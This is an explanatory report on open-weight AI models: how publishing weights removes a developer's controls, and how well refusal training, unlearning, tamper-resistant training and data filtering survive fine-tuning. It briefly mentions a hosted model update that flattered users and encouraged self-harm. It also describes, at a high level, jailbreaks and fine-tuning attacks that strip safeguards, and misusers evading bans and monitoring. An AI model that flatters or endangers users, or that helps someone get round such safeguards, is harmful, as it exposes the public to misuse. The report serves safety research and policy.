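# Open-weight AI models: how publishing the weights changes misuse risk, and whether safety commitments made before release can cover it

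## Open-weight models, hosted models and commitments made before release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) are available for anyone to download, run and modify. Most people instead use hosted models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on their provider's servers. Users reach a hosted model through a website or an API, which lets other software send requests, and they receive only the model's answers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has a complete working copy that the developer cannot take back.

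Several AI companies have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and to add protections or hold a model back if the tests find any. It is much less clear how well such promises work for open-weight models, which other people keep on their own computers, and these models are now capable enough for this to matter.

### Weights, and what it takes to run them

To run a language model, a program turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and ends with a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, the developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for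 the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes the weights as the product of a very resource-intensive process and as the component that defines how the model behaves. The code that carries out the calculation is short by comparison and largely standard, so anyone who has the weights has nearly all of the model.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Simon Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), and fits on an ordinary external drive. Running the model is harder, because the computer must keep the weights in fast memory, and a typical laptop has about a hundredth of what K3 needs. K3 and its successor, K3.1 Pro, have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the weights. In K3.1 Pro, that is about 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion,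 according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The design saves computation, but the computer must still hold all the weights in memory.

Smaller models need much less. Muse Spark Open, the 816-billion-weight model in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), fits into two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Meta designed the 30-billion-weight model in *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) for consumer hardware. Users can also run Muse Spark Open without owning the hardware, since seven companies offered it through their own APIs on the day Meta published it. Those companies can monitor how customers use the model, but a customer who objects can use the same weights elsewhere.

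### Fine-tuning and refusal training

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It adjusts weights that already encode language, facts and reasoning, so it costs a small fraction of what the original training did. Much of the appeal of open weights is that they can be adapted this way. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes two adapted models. One, released in Singapore, is for Southeast Asian languages and is based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese manufacturer BOE built the other, for display factories, by adding its own production-line data and engineering knowledge to open models.

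Developers also fine-tune their own models before release. In refusal training, they train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests in general. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so a person who holds the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing. The American company Thinking Machines did this to its own open-weight model, Inkling, before publishing it, and concluded in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that a developer releasing weights cannot count refusals as a durable safeguard.

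### Open weights and open source

Many people call open-weight models "open source". When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, announced them under the title *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). In software the term has a stricter meaning: the author publishes the source code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has also released a definition for AI. According to Özcan and colleagues, it keeps the same comprehensive standards. Most "open" AI releases don't meet it. Without the training data and code, an outsider can run and alter a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

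Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists Inkling's licence as Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits almost any use. But the company disclosed very little about the training data. The passage Willison quotes mentions public content from the internet, public data repositories and some third-party datasets, which would describe almost any language model.

Licences also vary. Meta's licence has what the company calls limited commercial terms, and many developers pay nothing under it. Moonshot's licence for the earlier Kimi K2 required businesses with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue to display the model's name in their products. Such terms can restrain a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but they do little to stop a determined misuser. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military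 purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. The risk of misuse therefore depends on whether people can get the weights. Data and code matter more for transparency, since they let outsiders check how a developer made the model.

### The range from hosted access to free download

A developer has several options between keeping a model to itself and publishing its weights. Thinking Machines describes a range that starts with API access for a limited group. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. It gave a small set of trusted organisations access first so they could prepare their defences. The next option is monitored general access, where anyone can sign up but the provider sees the traffic and can close an account.

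Hosted fine-tuning lets customers do more than send requests. They supply the training data and even the formula that scores the model's errors, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has an interest in recommending this stage, but it concedes that customers who can fine-tune can do more harm than those who can only send requests. The provider can still monitor use, maintain its guardrails and revoke access. A developer may also let vetted researchers examine a model's internal workings under controlled conditions. Free download is at the far end of the range, and the provider then loses the powers it keeps with hosted fine-tuning.

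Some models go from hosted access to published weights within days. Moonshot AI opened hosted access to K3.1 Pro in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, dated 23 October 2026, and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode reported their publication on 5 November. Other developers stop short of a full release. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 for fear of misuse. GPT-2 was very weak by current standards.

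### Who publishes weights, and why

Most of the capable open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, drew worldwide attention in early 2025 with its reasoning model R1. Alibaba is a technology conglomerate, and its Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion weights, nearly as many as K3. These Chinese models trail the best closed ones by a matter of months. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) cites Hugging Face data that put Chinese models at 41 percent of the site's downloads over the preceding year, the largest share of any country.

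The main American publishers are Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026 and the much smaller Muse Glimmer in August. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, was still drawing more than three million downloads a month when Casper, O'Brien and colleagues surveyed the field in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Thinking Machines, the company of former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, published Inkling on 15 July 2026 and acknowledges that stronger models exist.

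Companies give away models that are expensive to train partly because they can still sell related services. People's Daily lists cloud services that run the models, platforms for AI agents, and fine-tuning. Thinking Machines offers Inkling as a base for customers of Tinker. Free weights also attract firms that would not use a closed model because they want to keep confidential data on their own machines, cut costs or train a model for one narrow job. It is not yet clear whether this can sustain a business. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief on the Chinese developers, found their commercial strategies diverse and of uncertain long-term viability. It also judged that Chinese government support had played a substantial role but was not guaranteed to last. Hedlin notes that some open-weight developers in the United States have struggled to raise capital because investors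 doubt the economics of a free product.

Publishers also argue for open weights on principle, and that argument deserves consideration apart from their commercial motives. Thinking Machines holds that without strong open models, the skill of training and deploying AI would be concentrated in a few companies, leaving everyone else less able to understand, adapt or govern it. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from safety research. Casper and colleagues point out that R1's release allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Thinking Machines adds that researchers needed open weights to learn how shallow refusal training is. Chinese state media instead emphasize affordable access for poorer countries. They have an obvious interest in that account, but the Singapore model is a real example of a regional developer building on weights it could not easily have produced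 alone.

A company can publish some models for these reasons and still keep others closed. Meta has kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed for security and performance reasons, according to Kitson (2026), *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Thinking Machines may also decide case by case which models to publish, according to Axios.

### Commitments made before release

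A pre-deployment commitment is a developer's promise that if testing shows a model has a particular dangerous ability, it will apply a specified safeguard or not release the model. Developers set out these promises in a safety framework, a document that defines the abilities of concern, the thresholds, the tests and the safeguards required at each threshold. Such commitments are attractive because the company decides how to respond before it has a finished product it badly wants to sell. People can also agree on the response even if they disagree about when a dangerous ability will arrive.

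OpenAI's handling of its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 followed this form closely. The company's framework has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model meets if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold and therefore required stronger safeguards. Two days later it began the release, starting with business customers in a trusted-access programme. According to Wu (2026), in *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra*, the safeguards were stronger protections and monitoring against cyber misuse and unauthorised behaviour by the model, and tighter limits on who could use some of its advanced cyber abilities.

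Developers take the same approach to published weights. Meta says it evaluated Muse Spark Open under its own framework, found that the model met the thresholds for release, and gave it extra safety training because its weights would be public.

But the monitoring and access limits on Astra work because OpenAI runs the model, and a user running a downloaded copy could leave them out. A developer also cannot withdraw published weights if its pre-release tests turn out to be wrong. OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside evaluators found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm, but Casper and colleagues observe that it could not have reversed the release of gpt-oss-120b. If-then commitments in their usual form therefore assume that the developer still controls the model after release, and it is an open question whether any version can work without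 that control.

For published weights, such a commitment has to prevent proliferation, the spread of a dangerous ability to people the developer cannot identify or stop. Proliferation depends on what the model can do and who obtains it rather than on the number of downloads, so a single download of a dangerous model by a criminal group may be enough. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a harder case. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training before publishing it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's results on its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The published version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material included and 33.3 percent for the older K3. Removing the material lowered the success rate by about a tenth, and Moonshot still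 published a model more than twice as successful at the task as its last one. However, Moonshot also reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so an attacker choosing between the two would have gained little from K3.1 Pro.

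## What control a developer gives up by publishing weights

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can check who sent it, refuse it, record it, or change how the model handles the next one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, examines which common safety practices depend on this control. It adapts an earlier framework to open-weight models. For models of intermediate risk, the earlier framework relied on identity checks, API filters and oversight of where customers use the model. All three require the developer to control the interface between user and model, which someone running a downloaded copy doesn't use.

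The developer loses this control over each copy that someone downloads, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. For example, Moonshot can still ban a customer of its own Kimi service, but it cannot stop a person who has downloaded Kimi K3 from using it.

### The controls one by one

Providers of hosted models combine seven main controls, and they also guard the weights against theft.

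| Control | How it works on a hosted model | What it stops | What remains after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The provider asks for documents or other proof of identity before granting or restoring access | Anonymous use, and use by people the provider wants to exclude | The developer can vet the first people to download, but any of them can pass the file on |
| Input and output classifiers | Smaller AI models read requests and answers, and block those that look harmful | Recognisably harmful requests, including some that the main model would answer | The developer can publish its classifiers too, but users can leave them out |
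| Usage monitoring | The provider stores conversations and looks for patterns across sessions and accounts | Harmful projects that users split into innocent-looking requests | Indirect signs only, such as modified versions that people post in public |
| Account bans | The provider closes an account and any others it can link to the same person | Further use, until the person gets another account | Bans by companies that host the model, each covering only its own service |
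| Rate limits | The provider caps how much an account can use in a given period | Bulk misuse from a single account | The user's own hardware sets the only limit |
| Patching | The provider changes the model or its classifiers for everyone at once | Newly discovered ways round the safeguards | The developer can publish a new version, which users may ignore |
| Withdrawal | The provider switches the model off | All further use | The developer can stop distributing the model, but existing copies keep working |
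| Protection against theft | The provider limits which people and machines can reach the weights | A thief escaping all the controls above with a private copy | It has no purpose for weights that are already public |

The strongest hosted models rely heavily on classifiers to prevent misuse. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards and goes only to vetted organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable's classifiers block harmful and ambiguous cybersecurity requests, along with many that are probably harmless. Blocking the probably harmless requests frustrates legitimate users, but it means that a trick that gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only low-risk answers. A filter of this kind is separate from the model, so anyone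 running a downloaded copy can trivially disable it, as Casper and colleagues point out. If Anthropic published Fable's weights, the public would have something close to Mythos, apart from any refusals trained into the model.

A classifier usually judges a single exchange, whereas monitoring can connect many. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus better at spreading and at evading immunity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that investigators followed this up and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform hid their conversations by using a service that retained no data. Anthropic closed that gap for Fable by requiring 30 days' retention of customer data, a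 change that its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes as harmful to its relations with customers.

A developer that has published its weights has to rely on less direct evidence of how people use the model. Tse and colleagues suggest watching the modified versions that people post publicly, studying misuse of comparable hosted models, and sharing incident reports with other companies. Developers can also try to build a fingerprint into the weights to trace modified versions to their source, but a fingerprint is harder to maintain in published weights than on a hosted service. None of these methods would reveal what somebody does with the model on a private machine.

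Even on hosted models, users can get around rate limits by spreading their requests over many accounts. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with Alibaba did this to collect Claude's answers to train Qwen. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 850 a day per account, which might not look unusual for a business running automated coding tools. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) describes a cheaper method, in which open-source projects offer the free allowances of hosted services through their own interfaces. The researchers notified 64 services whose allowances were exposed this way.

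Theft of the weights would defeat all of these controls, so a provider has to protect the weights for as long as it wants to keep the model closed. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, without success.

A developer that plans to publish still needs this protection while it tests the model, since a thief could release the weights before the developer decides whether to. After publication, the weights are no longer secret, but people who download them need to know that nobody has tampered with the file. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models are often passed between many people, any of whom could add a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off).

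### What a patch can reach

Invented numbers can illustrate how much patching matters. Suppose attackers discover a way around a model's safeguards 30 days after release, and ten people a day then use it. The model remains useful to them until day 365, when something better replaces it.

| Illustrative case | How long the bypass works | Uses, at ten a day |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, patched on day 32 | 2 days | 20 |
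| Hosted model, patched on day 62 | 32 days | 320 |
| Downloaded model, never patched by the attackers | 335 days | 3,350 |

If the provider patches the hosted model in two days, the downloaded model allows about 170 times as much misuse as the hosted one. If the provider takes a month to notice and respond, the ratio drops to about ten. The advantage of hosting therefore depends heavily on how quickly the provider finds out about a problem.

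The figure for the downloaded model is probably too low, because someone with the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning soon after release, without waiting for anyone to discover a bypass. But the example counts uses rather than harm, and an attacker who loses access to one hosted model may move to another.

The developer of the downloaded model could also publish a corrected version on day 32, but it cannot guarantee that users will adopt the update (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A company that has built a chatbot on the model has good reason to install the fix, which protects it against misuse by its own customers, but people exploiting the bypass would want to keep the old version.

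A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but it cannot close an open-weight model again, which is why Tse and colleagues call such releases one-directional. Waiting disadvantages people who would have benefited from the model, but it leaves both options open.

### The June 2026 suspension of Fable and Mythos

Three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Until then, US export controls had mainly targeted chips and other hardware, Martin (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner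 ban*.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone late that day.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had used prompts to get past Fable's safeguards. Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected that such a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

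According to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, in late June the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with the new classifier in place for every user.

This worked because one company controlled all access to the models. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, no order to Anthropic could have disabled the copies people downloaded in the first three days.

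It is less clear that the suspension made anyone safer. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that several could also identify them, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, which could produce the same exploit demonstration too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, foreign users could get the ability that prompted the order from a model the US government could not withdraw. The order may still have reduced the risk that someone would find a more serious bypass and reach Fable's stronger abilities.

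The suspension also cut off a very large number of people who had done nothing wrong. Open weights are attractive partly because they protect users from this kind of disruption. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists a dependable base that providers cannot change or discontinue as one of the benefits of open weights.

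### Misuse of hosted models

Hosted controls also fail fairly often. Tse and colleagues concede that the contrast with open weights is less clear in practice than in principle, partly because customers can use hosted fine-tuning to override a model's safeguards. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report provides much more evidence. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of which had gone on for weeks.

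Stolen API keys were a recurring problem. An API key identifies a paying customer's software to the provider, so requests made with a stolen key appear to come from a legitimate customer. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist's software mixed its traffic with that of the keys' owners, and the campaign breached at least 14 of its 42 targets.

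Anthropic also describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but the group concealed what the software was for and divided the work between sessions. It test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude to help work out why. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

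Bans often kept users out only temporarily. The operator of the life-science platform regained access within days of being banned. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fabricated political news. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts in the Alibaba campaign, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool.

Other cases went better. Anthropic banned an advertising agency that used Claude to write for about 70 fake news websites, before the sites had built a real audience. It could not take the sites down, but it shared details that would help other companies act against them. Anthropic had an advantage over social media companies because it could see the operators preparing their material. Classifiers also limited how much help some users got. A researcher working on bird flu viruses that adapt to mammals exchanged thousands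 of messages with Claude over several weeks, but could do so only on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that their help was limited and mostly clerical. The only case in the report that involved Fable or a Mythos-class model was an attempt to copy the model's abilities.

We can't infer from these cases how often detection works, because Anthropic picked the most notable operations it had found and cannot count the ones it missed. But the cases do suggest that the two-day patch in the example above is an optimistic estimate of how long misuse lasts. Three weeks or a month is closer to the slower hosted case, in which hosting still prevented about nine-tenths of the misuse.

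### Monitoring as a deterrent

Late detection may still discourage attackers. The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who used a leading hosted model had to accept that the provider was logging everything. If the provider or an investigator later discovered the operation, defenders would learn its methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk was serious enough to limit attackers' use of AI agents.

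In Saxe's view, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 removed that risk in June 2026. Many users reported that it matched or nearly matched the leading hosted models at the coding work that hacking requires. It also runs on eight Nvidia H200 chips, about as many as one large server holds, so an attacker can use it "in a warehouse somewhere" without leaving logs with anyone.

Anthropic's report supports the claim that logs expose attackers. From one Russian-speaking espionage operation, the company recovered an operator's alias, a list of the group's malware and the names of more than 20 target organisations. Iranian propagandists hid their location with VPNs (services that disguise where a connection comes from) but told Claude their institutions and roles. A provider can pass such details to the authorities, but no comparable record exists when an attacker runs a model privately.

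The evidence for deterrence is weaker. Many of the people in Anthropic's report, including state-linked groups with a lot to lose, used Claude despite the logging. Stolen keys and resellers made the risk easier to accept. Anthropic was still disrupting operations in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2 came out. Some attackers presumably avoided hosted models, but Saxe does not estimate how many, and a provider's records don't include people who never signed up.

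Running a large model privately also takes money and skill. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But they add that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and republish the modified model for everyone else. Saxe expects an underground market in which criminals run open models and sell access, much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

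### What companies that host open models can enforce

Companies that offer open-weight models through their own APIs, as seven did with Muse Spark Open, can use most of the controls available to the developer of a closed model. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) lists rate limits, content filters, blocks on devices or internet addresses, and slowing down accounts that send requests too fast. It argues that serving a model is much easier to control than the model's own weaknesses, and that payment networks have used similar tools for decades to keep card fraud to about 7 cents per 100 dollars.

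The comparison with card fraud is weaker for open weights. A fraudster whose card stops working cannot set up a private payment network, but a customer banned by one host can take the same model to another host or run it independently. Users already look for the most permissive closed model. The life-science platform that Anthropic investigated automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. With open weights, the customer doesn't have to switch models, so a strict host may lose the customer without preventing the misuse.

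Cloud companies that rent out computing power are another possible point of control. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses proposals for them to verify customers' identities and keep records when customers train or run models. It concludes that such checks are necessary but insufficient, because people can run capable open models without using the few largest cloud providers. A cloud company would also struggle to tell an attacker from an ordinary business when the order is for only eight chips.

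Websites that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can make a model harder to find by removing it. Hugging Face is especially important because much of the software for running models on personal machines downloads them from there. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes it as approaching an "obligatory passage point". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removal is a significant barrier for many casual misusers. Removal does less against organised groups, which can keep their own copies and share them privately.

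No host can control a model that runs entirely on its user's own machines. Anthropic banned a consultant, probably based in Bamako, who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The ban ended Claude's help with the engineering, but Anthropic could not switch off the finished platform, because the intelligence service had installed it on its own premises with a locally run language model.

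## Which safeguards survive in a downloaded model

Once someone has downloaded a model, only the safeguards inside its weights still apply. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, forget dangerous knowledge, or resist later fine-tuning, or they can keep dangerous material out of its training data. Keeping the material out has held up best in tests, but an attacker who already had the right data could probably undo it on a small model for less than $100.

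Researchers usually test a safeguard by fine-tuning the protected model on the forbidden subject and counting the steps, or adjustments of the weights, before the ability returns. Step counts are convenient for comparing safeguards, but they are a poor guide to how hard an attack is in practice, which depends on the money, data and skill it requires.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training. The later, much shorter refusal training leaves that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes an earlier study which found that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" around a model's abilities, and that further fine-tuning can quickly revive the abilities underneath.

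Thinking Machines cites research showing that a model's refusals depend mostly on the first few words of its answer, and that a single direction in the model's internal activity largely controls them. An attacker can therefore remove the refusals by changing very little of the model, and the rest keeps working.

Some models' refusals fail even when the weights are unchanged. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), published in May by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request made directly, on subjects including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The researchers then tried three ways of manipulating the prompt, and the model complied with 98 to 100 percent of the requests in every area. The quickest method took an attacker about 15 minutes and the slowest about 150. The model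 kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while answering.

The quickest method was also the most successful. Someone had already posted it on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new one. Struppek and colleagues ran all their tests through DeepSeek's API, where the company could still block the method, but it would keep working on downloaded copies.

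An attacker who has the weights has more options. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights under nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For every model, at least one attack pushed the score above 0.74. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, some of the tampered models agreed to everything but were probably too damaged to give much practical help.

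Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to remove them themselves. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models already exist in versions fine-tuned to disable the safeguards. Companies can also weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model on their own harmless data. Refusal training is still worth doing because it stops casual requests to the original model, but it offers little protection against anyone who makes an effort.

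### Unlearning, and how the knowledge returns

If refusals fail because the model still has the knowledge, developers can try to remove it. In unlearning, a developer trains a finished model further so that it does badly on one subject but keeps its other abilities. In a common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the developer feeds the model text on the unwanted subject and adjusts the weights until the numbers passing between the model's layers resemble random noise. On other text, the training keeps those numbers close to their original values. The resulting model does much worse on questions about the subject, sometimes little better than guessing.

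However, the knowledge usually comes back quickly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested this with circuit breaking, a related method that also scrambles the model's internal activity on chosen subjects. They applied it to biology knowledge relevant to weapons, then fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia text, and the protection soon stopped working. The Wikipedia text could not have taught the model the biology, so the weights must still have contained it.

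*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) explains this by the way a trained model is organised, which doesn't let a developer remove one ability cleanly. In their tests, Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they fine-tuned a model that had unlearned medicine with RMU, its errors on medical papers dropped steeply almost at once. Models trained on data with the medical text filtered out improved more gradually. At 1.8 billion weights, the RMU model caught up with an unprotected model after a thirteenth of the fine-tuning that the best filtered model needed, and RMU's disadvantage grew with model size.

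A low test score after unlearning is weak evidence that a model has forgotten anything. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that supposedly unlearned information was often easy to recover. They also found that scores on WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, were sometimes unrelated to whether a model had lost that knowledge.

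### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamper-resistant training tries to deal with later fine-tuning in advance. The developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, sees how much of the dangerous ability returns, and adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack does worse. The best-known method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, express as a search for the weights that minimise two penalties:

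$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}} \cdot L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the published weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after an attacker has fine-tuned them. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is a penalty that is low when the attacked model still does badly on the dangerous subject, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the simulated attacks. $L_{\text{retain}}$ penalises any loss of ordinary ability, and is needed because a model with random weights would resist every attack but be useless. The two $\lambda$ values set how much each penalty counts.

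The team started from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, applied unlearning, and then ran 750 rounds of this training against simulated attacks of 64 steps each. When the penalty trained the model to make the attacker's errors as large as possible, the attacker did badly for the first few steps and then recovered. A penalty that trained for uncertainty, so that the attacked model spread its predictions over many possible next words, worked better, and the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any point.

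The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice biosecurity questions each model answered correctly. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | General knowledge | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack, average of 26 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU unlearning | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

These were impressive results for 2024, but TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12.6 points in this experiment and by an average of 10.6 across biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Few developers would accept that loss in a product competing with other free models. TAR also helped much less with refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9 percent of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model.

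The formula averages over only the attacks the developer thought to simulate, and a real attacker can choose others. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning not used in its training.

Qi and colleagues, from Princeton and Google, showed that an attacker needed only small changes to get past TAR and a similar defence, RepNoise. Their attacks were largely of the kinds that each defence was supposed to withstand. According to an earlier account, TAR could resist as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

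Researchers tested RepNoise using the published model, code, data and settings, changing only the order of the training examples. Over five runs, each with a different random order, this was enough to make the defence fail. Random variation also made TAR fail. Small changes to the fine-tuning settings or the format of the test questions could also make a defence look far weaker than its developers had reported. The revised TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

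Qi and colleagues compare claims of tamper resistance to the ratings on household safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, so a buyer knows what it will and won't stop. A claim that a model is "tamper-resistant" is much less useful unless it also specifies which attacks the model can withstand and how much effort they involve.

Hossain and colleagues later tested 21 models, including five specially defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of them trained with TAR. None of the five resisted every attack. Their tests measured refusals, whereas TAR's best original results were for weapons knowledge, so this is not a direct retest of the table above. But Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a much wider set of studies. Developers often report resistance to thousands of examples or more, while outside testers find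 that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an attacker can undo current methods in minutes with dozens of examples.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Knowledge is so hard to remove from a finished model that a developer may do better to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and from AISI, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They used all the text for some models and a filtered version for others.

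The filter targeted biology that an expert on biological weapons would know but that doesn't amount to instructions for making anything. The team used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on these subjects. The strictest version of the filter dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training set and 9.4 percent in a short final stage of training. A less strict version passed the flagged documents in the final stage to a classifier, which restored the harmless ones and reduced the share removed there to about 5 percent. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation used in training.

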